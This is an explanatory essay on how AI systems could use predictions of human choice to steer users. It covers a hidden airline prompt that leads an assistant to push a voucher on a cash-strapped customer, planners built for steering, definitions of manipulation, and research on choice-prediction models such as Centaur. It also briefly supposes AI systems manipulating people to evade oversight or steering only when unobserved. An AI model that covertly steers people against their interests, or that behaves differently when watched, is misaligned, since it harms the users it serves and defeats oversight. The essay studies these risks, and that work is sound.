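# How AI systems could use predictions of human choice to steer users

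## The argument that a system which predicts choices could steer them

Many AI systems predict what people will choose. Online shops use them to guess a customer's next purchase, and streaming services use them to guess the next film. A system could use the same predictions to decide what to do next, so that the person chooses whatever suits the system's objective. Steering is anything done to make a person more likely to make a particular choice. Shopkeepers, doctors and parents do it every day, mostly without harm. The worry is that AI might do it with a detailed model of each person, in many conversations at once, towards ends the person cannot see.

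*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An airline customer tells a chat assistant that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write fluent replies. One company, the developer, trained the model, and the airline, the operator, deploys it and writes its standing instructions, or system prompt. In one sentence of that prompt, which the customer never sees, the airline instructs the assistant to promote the voucher. The assistant recommends the voucher and gives the customer's shortage of money as the reason.

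The larger argument concerns an assistant equipped with more than a one-sentence instruction. It would have a predictive model of choice, which gives the probability that a person will take each option, based on the situation and the person's past behaviour. It would also have a reward, a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 if the customer takes the voucher and 0 if not. The assistant could then compare messages. To use invented figures, the model might give a customer who has read only the two amounts a 10% chance of taking the voucher, and a 30% chance if the assistant also points out that the voucher arrives within the hour while the refund takes ten working days. The gain of 20 percentage points is the treatment effect of mentioning speed, meaning the difference an action makes to the probability of a choice, compared with not taking the action.

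A planner is the part of a system that compares the predicted results of different sequences of the system's actions and picks one sequence. Imagine that half the customers need the money this week, and that 50% of them take the voucher when they hear about speed. Only 10% of the other customers take it after the same message, which gives the average of 30%. But 20% of those other customers would take it if they heard that it stays valid for two years. The best plan is therefore to ask when the customer needs the money, then give whichever message suits the answer. Customers then take the voucher 35% of the time. The question doesn't sell the voucher by itself, and it looks like good service to the customer.

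In symbols, for a single message, the planner looks for the action *a* that makes this sum largest:

Σ P(*c* | *x*, *a*) · R(*c*)

Here *x* is the information the system has about the situation, *c* is a choice open to the customer, and R(*c*) is the reward for that choice. For a sequence, the planner repeats the calculation for every answer the customer might give. It matters that the probability is conditioned on *a*. A model that has learned only from records of past customers gives P(*c* | *x*), which may not correctly predict the effect of a message nobody has sent yet.

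A policy is a rule for choosing what the system does next, based on everything it has observed so far. A planner can work out a policy afresh at each turn. Developers can also produce one in advance through training, by letting the system try many replies and adjusting it to give higher-reward replies more often. An assistant trained this way might ask the useful question about dates without comparing any sequences at the time.

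### The six conditions

A good predictive model does not steer anyone by itself. The argument needs six conditions:

1. The system predicts the user's choices.
2. It has information about how its own actions change those choices.
3. It can plan sequences of actions.
4. It has access to the user.
5. Steering serves its objective.
6. Neither the user nor anyone else notices the steering and corrects it.

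Without prediction, a system can only push everybody the same way, which moves some people, as a billboard does. Predicting what the average customer will choose allows crude steering, and predicting what a particular customer will choose allows more precise steering. Steering also requires knowing how the system's actions affect choices. This requirement is easy to overlook because that knowledge often comes from the same data as the predictions. For example, a streaming service may find that its subscribers pick comedies on Friday evenings. That forecast could be excellent, but the service can't change the day of the week. To steer subscribers, it would need to have learned how a trailer or a different order of titles affects what they choose.

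Planning lets a system use a series of messages to steer a user, which matters when reaching the desired choice requires steps that achieve nothing on their own, like the question about dates. A system that looks only one message ahead can still steer, and training can build the results of planning into a policy.

Access covers what information a system can get about a user, which parts of the user's view it controls, how often it can try again, and what it can observe of the user's response. A political scientist's model might accurately predict how each household votes and still steer nobody, because it runs on a university server and sends no messages. The objective determines which choices the system steers users toward. If the airline's assistant were rewarded whenever the customer took the option worth more to the customer, the same predictions would lead it to recommend the refund.

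Resistance comes last because it can undo everything before it. The customer can subtract 150 from 420 or call a friend, and a newspaper can publish the system prompt. But outsiders often have little information. According to Jiang and colleagues, an auditor such as a consumer-protection body sees the conversation between customer and assistant but not the instructions behind it.

Existing systems combine these conditions differently. A navigation app predicts which turn a driver will take, plans the whole route and can advise the driver until the journey ends, but its objective is mostly the driver's own. In an automated A/B test, which the Cardiff University blog post *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) discusses, software shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and keeps the one that sells more. The software doesn't predict what any individual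 will do or plan ahead, but it directly measures the effects of its own actions and has a goal, which is to increase sales. In the laboratory games where planning systems have steered human players, the experimenters supplied the access and the goal, so those games are mainly evidence about prediction, knowledge of effects and planning.

The six conditions affect one another, so it would be a mistake to estimate the danger by multiplying their separate probabilities. A system with long access to a user can learn the effects of its actions by trying things and watching the response. An operator with a strong commercial interest has a reason to pay for better predictions. But the more often a system steers the same people, the more chances they have to notice.

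### Whose objective the steering serves

"Steering serves the system's objective" can mean three things, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

In the airline case, the objective is the operator's goal. The airline would rather issue vouchers than pay cash, so it writes this into the prompt, and the assistant complies. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this arrangement in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, where they warn that the organisations offering AI assistants are often for-profit companies with considerable power to shape their users' decisions.

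The objective can also be a score that the system learned to raise in training, in which case it may steer users without anyone having asked it to. If a feed is trained to get likes, and posts that work on readers' emotions get more of them, training favours those posts. Such an objective contains an influence incentive, meaning that the system can raise its score by changing the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define AI manipulation, gives a less obvious example: a recommender system, the software that selects what a user sees, may have an incentive to make users more predictable. If the score measures how well recommendations match the user's choices, the system can raise it by learning the user's tastes or by narrowing them. A score for accuracy alone can therefore reward steering when the predictions reach the user.

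Finally, in the most speculative of the three senses, the objective could be a goal of the system's own, which it carries from task to task and pursues even where no instruction or reward calls for it. Such a goal would also have come from training, but it would keep guiding behaviour after the scoring had stopped. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* raises the possibility that future AI agents might deceive and manipulate people for ends of their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that in scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, manipulation could help the system evade oversight.

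In principle, one can tell these sources of steering apart by changing one thing at a time. If the assistant goes back to recommending the refund when the sentence about vouchers is deleted from the airline's prompt, the push came from the operator. If it still recommends the voucher, the push probably came from training. Jiang and colleagues allow for this, since models also push options on their own. Showing that the system has a goal of its own would take different evidence, perhaps that it steers towards the same end under operators who want different things, or that it stops steering whenever someone is checking.

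### What makes steering manipulative

Steering includes both a doctor's warning and a swindler's sales pitch. Manipulation is the kind of steering that works by bypassing a person's reasoning or hiding its aim, rather than by giving the person good reasons. Philosophers have argued over both parts of this definition.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) proposes four criteria for manipulation. Incentive is whether the system's objective rewards changing the person. Intent is whether the system behaves as though it were reasoning or planning towards that change. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of the attempt, and harm is whether the person ends up worse off. The paper's definition leaves out harm. Under it, a system manipulates a person if it behaves as if it had an incentive to change them and intended to do so covertly.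 The "as if" lets an observer judge the system by its behaviour without deciding whether software can intend anything.

Leaving out harm is sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop her does her good. Most people would still say he manipulated her, and that an honest way of helping would have been better if he could have found one.

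Whether manipulation must be covert is harder to settle. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making in ways the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Much of the recent work on AI follows them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. The standard objection is that most people call a guilt trip manipulation even though its target usually knows exactly what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is typically an attempt at hidden influence that has failed to stay hidden. Other philosophers argue that the intention must be hidden, rather than the influence, but nagging can be manipulative too, and a teenager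 who nags for a new phone hides neither. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* concludes that covertness is a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation, which seems about right.

Rival accounts define manipulation as influence that compromises or bypasses a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as persuasion that compromises reasoning, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the person's scrutiny. But "compromises" and "bypasses" are hard to define. Read literally, they apply to subliminal advertising as people imagine it and almost nothing else, since guilt trips and flattery still work through the target's deliberation. A looser reading includes every influence that is not strictly rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would count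 graphic pictures of smokers' lungs and dressing well for an interview as manipulation.

Some manipulation depends on the target reasoning well. A politician may fill his speeches with scripture because he expects religious voters to infer that he is like them and vote for him. Cases like this led the philosopher Moti Gorin to define manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses the target's rationality. Michael Klenk drops the requirement that the failure be deliberate. On his account, a manipulator is careless about whether the method used reveals any reasons to the target. This account suits software well, because a system that selects messages by their effect on sales has no component that checks whether they give good reasons.

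Cardiff University's post argues that definitions of manipulation with an "or" in them leave unexplained what its different forms have in common and give designers conflicting instructions. Both criticisms are fair, but nobody has found a single criterion that covers both the guilt trip and the hidden voucher instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the distinction between manipulation and legitimate influence contentious. Three cases show where that distinction fails.

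### Three test cases

The airline's assistant tells the customer, truthfully, that the voucher arrives within the hour and the refund in ten working days. It chose this argument because it works on people who are short of money. Incentive and intent are both present. The customer can see the argument and weigh it, so on a reasoning account it looks like ordinary persuasion. But the customer cannot see why the assistant chose it. For Gorin, that reason could make the reply manipulative, because the assistant chose the argument for its effect and not for its merit. Jiang and colleagues instead label a reply exploitative if any sentence uses the customer's disclosed situation as a reason, or as pressure, to take the operator's option. They exempt arguments based on the merits of the options.

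It is better to judge the assistant by what it leaves out. If it also says that the airline would prefer the customer to take the voucher and that the voucher is worth $270 less, it has persuaded the customer, however precisely it chose its words. If it omits both facts, it has hidden its aim, even though what it said was true.

The next case is a default that helps the user: an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. The employer intends to change what staff do, and nobody is worse off. But the default works mainly because people tend to leave settings alone, not because it gives them reasons to enrol. Defenders say that some default is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway carriage cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this hardly excuses a man who bumps a rival job candidate out of the door. Susser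 and colleagues ask whether the influence is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. By that standard, a pension default with a clear notice and an easy exit is steering without manipulation. The same default in the small print is mildly manipulative, but may still be justified by how it helps people in retirement.

In the last case, a recommender shifts its users' tastes although nobody intended it. Engineers set it to increase viewing time, and after a year its users like angrier videos than they did before. Accounts that require a manipulator with intentions cannot count this as manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* uses intent to separate systems that manipulate incidentally from those that do so purposefully, since the law's prohibition covers techniques that someone uses purposefully. Cardiff University's post criticizes this approach. A designer may only want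 a good website but let an automated test install an exploitative one, and many people would still call the outcome manipulative.

Whether the shift in users' tastes counts as manipulation depends on how it came about. If tastes drifted because the catalogue was narrow, the shift was a side effect and the recommender did not steer anyone. But if training kept the angrier videos because they turned people into longer viewers, then changing users is part of how the system earns its score. The system acts as if it were aiming at that change, without giving users reasons for it, which makes it manipulation even though no person planned it.

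### From advertising to adaptive platforms

The idea that people's choices can be steered is older than AI systems that predict them. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", and philosophers debated the charge in the 1980s. Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued that advertising which conveys no information can be manipulative. Robert Arrington thought it very seldom was, and Michael Phillips later assembled a large body of evidence that the critics vastly overestimated its power. Advertisers of that period had a goal and some access to consumers, but they could make only rough predictions about groups and could not adjust a poster to the person walking past.

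Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein changed the debate in 2008 with the nudge, a deliberate adjustment to the setting in which people choose, such as putting healthier dishes at eye level in a cafeteria. Nudges draw on research into cognitive bias, which shows how a default or a change of wording affects people on average. Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges to benefit the people being nudged, but in 2014 the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that digital commerce would let firms discover and exploit the limits of each individual consumer's ability to look after their own interests.

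The worry reached a wide public from 2016 on through the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that claimed to match political advertisements to voters' personality traits. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could do so. Both episodes involve claims about what the companies were able to do, and neither shows that anyone's choice changed.

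In 2019, Susser and colleagues added an account of why digital platforms differ from the billboard. A platform collects data on its users, uses it to arrange what they see in real time, and keeps learning from how they respond. Because the same software takes the measurements and controls the display, it forms a closed loop in which the system adjusts its next action after each response. Chat assistants have since brought this loop into conversation, where people state their circumstances outright, as the airline's customer did.

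## How accurately models predict human choices

The probabilities in the airline example were invented. A real system would need to estimate them from records of what people have done, and psychologists were building models to do this long before language models existed. The best current models predict a stranger's next move in a familiar laboratory task quite well. They do worse when the task is new or when they have to simulate a long series of choices, and they are surprisingly poor at identifying how one person differs from another.

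### How researchers build and score a choice model

Researchers fit a predictive model of choice by adjusting its parameters until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made. A flexible model can do this by memorising those choices, so researchers test it on data they left out of the fitting. Holding out some of the participants tests whether the model works for new people, while holding out whole experiments tests whether it works in new situations, which is a much harder test.

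The usual score is the negative log-likelihood. For *T* choices, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, write it as:

−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ(choice made)

The score for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. These scores are averaged across all choices, and a lower average is better. A model that was always certain and right would average 0, and one that gave even odds on every choice between two options would average 0.69.

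Suppose three airline customers choose, in turn, the refund, the refund and the voucher. Model A gave those choices probabilities of 90%, 80% and 10%, while model B gave them 60%, 60% and 40%. Both models predicted two of the three choices correctly, but B scores 0.65 and A scores 0.88, where lower is better. A does worse than a model that always gives each option 50%, because it gave the third customer a 90% chance of choosing the refund. This is a sensible way to score a model that might be used for steering, because a planner multiplies the probabilities by rewards. If the model is overconfident, the planner can pick a bad message even when the model's best guesses are usually right.

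### From hand-written theories to learned models

For most of the history of the subject, researchers wrote the formulas themselves. The best-known example is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. It replaces each amount of money with a subjective value and each probability with a decision weight. In their 1992 version, the value of a gain *x* is *x*^0.88, and a loss of the same size counts 2.25 times as much. The weight for the probability *p* of a gain is:

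w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ about 0.61

A 1% chance of winning therefore counts as if it were about 5.5%, and a 99% chance as if it were about 91%. This helps explain why people buy lottery tickets and will pay a lot to turn a near-certainty into a certainty. To predict how likely each choice is, researchers add a rule that makes people more likely, but not certain, to choose the option with the higher total.

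Prospect theory has no account of learning. Reinforcement-learning models fill that gap for tasks in which people choose again and again and see what they win. A simple one keeps an estimated value *V* for each option and, after a reward *r*, moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

Here α is the learning rate. In Namazova and colleagues' simulated learner, α is 0.5 and both options start with a value of 0.5. One win, worth 1, raises the chosen option's value to 0.75. A second formula converts the values into probabilities, which gives that option a 65% chance of being chosen next time.

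Given enough data, a neural network can find the formulas instead of researchers writing them. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and co-authors trained one on about 13,000 choice problems involving risk. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that this network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. The network arrived at prospect theory's S-shaped value curve without being given it, so the theory was roughly right. It also showed that the theory was incomplete, because the value people put on an outcome depends on its context in ways nobody had yet formalised.

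Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, found something similar for learning. In their online game, 862 people repeatedly chose among four buttons whose payouts drifted over time. The best hand-written reinforcement-learning model predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25% for random guessing. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one choice to the next, predicted 68.3%.

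To find the source of the difference, the experimenters kept the structure of the hand-written model but replaced its formulas with neural networks that could learn any formula. This version reached only 60.8%. The problem was evidently the model's memory rather than the shape of its equations, because people do not reduce their past to one running score per option. This suggests that a company trying to predict its users would find the full sequence of each user's actions more useful than a summary of it.

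### Centaur

These models each handle one kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model, called Centaur, that handles any experiment that can be put into words. They first collected data from 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They then rewrote each participant's session as plain text, including the instructions, what was on the screen and which key the participant pressed. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, includes gambles, memory tests, games of repeated choice and tasks in which people learn to sort objects into categories.

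They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, meaning they continued its training on the new collection. They scored the model only on its predictions of what participants did, not on the text of the instructions. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained additional ones amounting to 0.15% of the total. The work took about five days on a single graphics processor, which is very little by industry standards.

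Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants from training and used them to compare Centaur with the original Llama and 14 established cognitive and statistical models. They also tested Centaur on experiments not in Psych-101. The table gives the negative log-likelihoods.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
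| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Altered task, with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On the familiar experiments, a score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice the person made, compared with about 57% for the cognitive models. The gain of about seven percentage points is modest, but Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

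The comparison also makes Centaur look slightly better than it should, because Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with a single set of parameters for everybody. As Namazova and colleagues point out, psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately and then predict that person's remaining choices.

The new cover story came from the two-step task, a game in which a player's first choice affects which second choice they get. Players flew spaceships in the training data and rode magic carpets in the test, and Centaur coped with the change. The altered task was Maggie's farm, which has three options, while the closest training experiment has two. The cognitive model did badly there, given that assigning equal odds to the three options would score 1.10, but its parameters had been fitted to the two-option game. Logical reasoning had no suitable rival model for comparison,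 and the scores in that row can't be compared with those in other rows because the number of possible answers differs between tasks.

Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. In another study, where people had to predict the moves of either a human or an artificial player, Centaur correctly predicted the human player's moves 64% of the time and the artificial player's 35%. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives 64% as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments, but that figure comes from this one study.

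### Whether Centaur follows the task

A model could do well on Psych-101 without using the instructions participants were given. Some people press the same key several times in a row and others alternate, so a model that has learned such patterns can predict the next key press from the last few. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from these patterns. They found that it beat specialised models even when they removed the task description, and that it did worse on other tasks when they removed the record of past choices.

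Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the input for the four tasks on which Centaur performed best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when it had only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

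The evidence is good for the two tasks in which key presses alone were enough to predict choices. The other results are less damaging than they look. With the instructions removed, the text still describes every item on the screen and every payoff, so a reader could often work out the task. The order to output J is a strange test of a model meant to predict a participant. If the rest of the text shows the participant pressing both keys, a good forecaster should ignore the order. In all four tasks, Centaur also predicted best when the original text was intact, so it was making some use of the text beyond the key presses.

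Oh and Gobet ran the broadest check so far, using smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur. They divided the text into instructions, items shown, feedback and past choices, then replaced the specific items and feedback with generic placeholders, keeping the layout but removing the content. Across 27 experiments, this destroyed 75.7% of what the models had learned, and their predictions fell below chance. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models' accuracy comes entirely from past choices. The percentage may somewhat overstate how much the models rely on content, though. Missing information alone should reduce predictions only to chance, so the odd placeholder text probably confused the models as well.

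They also shuffled the order of the trials, which made no difference in an experiment with independent trials but hurt the predictions in one where each trial depended on earlier responses. A model that uses the structure of the task should behave this way. This doesn't refute the shortcut objection, but most likely these models use both the task and the habits, in proportions that vary between experiments.

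The Centaur team did not respond when Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's critique. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who had no part in either study, told Live Science that the broader programme "is not refuted" but that the critics had shifted the burden of proof. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, comes closest to a reply. It introduces Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 208,021 participants. On tasks that were not in its training data, Centaur again predicted people better than the model it was built from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence against plain memorisation, but it does not settle how much of the gain comes from habits of repeating and alternating, which could carry over to new tasks too.

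Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting behavior does not explain it, and that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experiment is changed in simple ways, because it lacks basic human limits. Critics cited by Science (2025) complain that it recalls more digits and reacts faster than people can. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur reproduces the mix of strategies people use in the two-step task, but points out that it has no explicit mechanism for the planning that some of those strategies require. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Centaur would probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, even if no human produced them.

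These are serious complaints for psychology, but they matter less for steering, since a shop does not need to know why a customer buys. The exception is the point about human limits, because a system that overestimates people's memory would misjudge how much of a long message they take in.

### From the next choice to a whole sequence

Most of the scores above come from predicting one choice at a time, with the person's real earlier choices as input. A planner that compares sequences of actions has to predict the user's reply to its first message, then use that prediction to predict the reply to its second message, and so on. Errors can build up because each prediction depends on the earlier ones.

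Namazova and colleagues show that a model can be much better at predicting a person's next choice than at simulating a whole series of choices. For example, a person might pick the left-hand option 55 times, notice that it has stopped giving rewards, and then pick the right-hand option 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice would be correct on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the same model started with the left-hand option and generated its own choices from there, it would never switch to the right.

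In one game, one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did. When Centaur played the game itself, however, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed its choice. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people must discover an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Centaur, which was not trained on this test, was worse than a specialised model at both predicting choices and playing.

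The two teams seem to disagree about the horizon task, in which players choose between two options and have either one free choice or six. Binz and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as much as people did (54.12 points on average against 52.78) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices ahead of them. The findings can both be right, because Centaur can match people's totals without matching their pattern from one choice to the next.

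This weakness affects a closed-loop system less, because the system can correct its forecast after each real response, whereas a plan fixed in advance depends entirely on the simulated sequence. The same problem arises when someone practises a steering policy on a learner model, which is a neural network trained to imitate people in a task.

### Simulating particular people

Targeted steering depends on knowing how one person differs from others. One approach is to describe the person to a language model and ask it to answer as they would. Binz and colleagues tested this at scale in their 2026 paper and found almost no effect. Before each transcript, they inserted a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results on file. The effect on predictions of individual choices ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard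 deviations. It was negligible even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

One likely reason is that the transcript already contained the person's earlier choices, and a few dozen of these may be a better guide to how someone plays a game than their age and schooling. If so, the finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because a platform with records of behaviour may not need a profile.

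Models predict people better when given richer descriptions of them, at least for survey answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and co-authors had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person. The model's answers matched about 69% of the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model was less accurate at predicting choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger.

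Researchers now often call such simulations digital twins. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and co-authors (2025) compared people with their twins in 19 studies and found that the twins' answers were about 75% accurate. But simulations that used only demographic details were just as accurate, and the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because an answer near the average is close to most people's answers but doesn't distinguish one person from another. Detailed personal information did raise the correlation, so the twins captured some individual differences, but not much.

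Language models also tend to overestimate how rationally people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are*, Ryan Liu and co-authors (2024) asked leading models of the time to predict people's choices between gambles. The models' predictions favoured the option with the higher average payoff more than people's actual choices did.

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it further, a step called post-training, to make it a helpful assistant or a better reasoner. In 2026, Binz and colleagues reported that post-training made models from three families worse at predicting human behaviour, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. They suggest that base models may pick up human biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites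 them. In the Qwen family, the decline from post-training grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, although the base models kept improving.

So the assistant that talks to a customer may predict the customer's choices less accurately than the base model it was built from. This protects customers only weakly, because the differences are small and a company can use a separate model for the forecasts.

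### Individuals, groups and people's own inconsistency

A model can accurately predict how many people in a group will make a choice while having little ability to predict which people will make it. Suppose 70 of 100 customers take the refund. A model that gives every customer a 70% chance of doing so predicts the group's total exactly. If it has to predict a single choice for each customer, it will predict a refund every time and be wrong about 30 of them, with no way to identify which 30. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of behaviour, ranks models separately on predicting individuals and on predicting the spread of answers in a group.

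The evidence that models can predict the choices of groups is stronger. Binz and colleagues noted in 2026 that earlier studies got human-like results for whole populations by using the same kind of personal description that had failed to improve predictions for individuals. In 2025 they had found that Centaur reproduced the spread of strategies across players of the two-step task, including players who planned ahead, players who repeated whatever had been rewarded, and players who mixed the two. A forecast for the group can be enough for a company that sends everyone the same message, but the question about dates in the airline example requires a forecast for the individual.

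People do not always repeat their own choices, which also limits how accurately any model can predict an individual's choices. Park and co-authors asked their participants the same survey questions again two weeks later, and people matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The agents matched 69% of the participants' answers. The 85% usually cited from the study is 69% divided by 81%, which means the agents were 85% as accurate as the participants were at matching their own answers.

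A model's accuracy can exceed the 81%, because predicting a person's usual choice can beat that person's own consistency. If someone picks tea over coffee nine times out of ten, at random, they will make the same choice on two occasions 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts tea will be right 90% of the time. Even a perfect model of this person would have a negative log-likelihood of 0.33 rather than 0, because their choices are partly random.

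The noise ceiling is the best achievable score, and Oh and Gobet argue that models like Centaur are most useful for estimating it. They trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On familiar experiments, model size made little difference, and with enough trainable parameters added during fine-tuning, a model of 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times larger. Each doubling of the training data also helped less than the one before. These results are what one would expect if the models had extracted most of what is predictable in those experiments, though Oh and Gobet allow that a different training method might extract more.

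### From the laboratory to real purchases

Oh and Gobet tested their models on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were absent from the training data. The eight models they could compare most fairly scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on familiar experiments and between 0.79 and 1.03 on the new ones, where the larger models were clearly better. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. Training on many laboratory tasks evidently teaches a model more about those tasks than about people in general.

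A real purchase differs more from the Psych-101 data than any of those experiments do. A shopper chooses among thousands of products, can leave at any time and spends their own money. Binz and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their data excluded anything that couldn't be put into text and leaned heavily towards participants from rich, Western, educated populations. Other teams have since trained models on social surveys and social media. Those data are closer to ordinary life but still don't cover purchases.

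Yuxuan Lu and co-authors (2025) tested language models on records of 31,865 real online shopping sessions. Given a session so far, models prompted without further training predicted the shopper's next action correctly about 12% of the time. Fine-tuning a small model on such records raised this to about 17%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 68% in the four-button game, because a shopper's next action could be almost any click or search. But they show that a model's general ability to produce believable human behaviour does not make up for a lack of data from the setting itself.

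A large online shop has records of millions of people choosing among the same products on the same pages, and it usually needs to predict only what a new visitor will do there. This is closer to the test on which Centaur did best, predicting new people's choices in a familiar task, than to the tests on which such models struggled.

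## Why predicting a choice differs from knowing how to change it

Ann and Ben shop at the same online store. Ann will buy a coffee machine with probability 0.90 whether or not the store sends her a message about it. Ben will buy one with probability 0.40 without a message and 0.55 with one. Ann is more likely to buy, and her choice is easier to predict, but only Ben's choice is affected by the message, which raises the chance that he buys by 15 percentage points. If each message costs money, the store should message Ben rather than Ann.

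*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a weather forecast is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, but a physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with it and without it. Similarly, a store can use a sales forecast to order stock, but to choose which customers to message, it needs to know how a message would change what they buy.

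### Observing a message and sending one

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes predicting a choice from knowing how to change it. P(buy | message) is the share of buyers among the people who happened to get the message. A planner needs P(buy | do(message)), the share who would buy if the store sent the message to everyone.

Suppose the store has 100 customers like Ann and 100 like Ben. Last year a salesperson who preferred writing to keen customers messaged 80 of the Anns and 20 of the Bens. On average, 83 of the 100 recipients would buy, compared with 50 of the 100 others. Comparing the groups suggests that the message raises the chance of buying by 33 percentage points, but its true average effect across all 200 customers is 7.5 points.

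A more accurate predictor doesn't solve this problem. *2-Step Agent* (2026) proves this with two imaginary worlds. In one, people have received on average one unit more than the standard dose of a treatment, and each extra unit raises their outcome by one. In the other, they have received on average one unit less, and each extra unit lowers their outcome by one. Among people with the same characteristics, outcomes are distributed the same way in both worlds, so the best predictor based on those characteristics is the same too. Its probabilities are exactly right, but someone who uses it to choose a treatment can do harm if they guess wrong about past doses.

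### How a system can learn treatment effects

The most reliable method is a randomised trial. The store tosses a coin for each customer and sends the message on heads. Keen and reluctant customers then end up in both groups in similar proportions, so the difference in sales estimates the effect of the message. For customers with characteristics *x*, the average effect is:

τ(*x*) = P(buy | message, *x*) − P(buy | no message, *x*)

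This subtraction is valid because the coin, and not the customer's keenness, decided who got the message.

An adaptive experiment changes how likely people are to receive each option as results come in. A bandit algorithm, for example, tries several messages and gradually sends the better ones more often, while still trying the others occasionally. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, mention that LinkedIn has used bandits to place advertisements and Yahoo has used them to pick news stories. These systems learn the effects of what they show people during normal operation, without a separate study.

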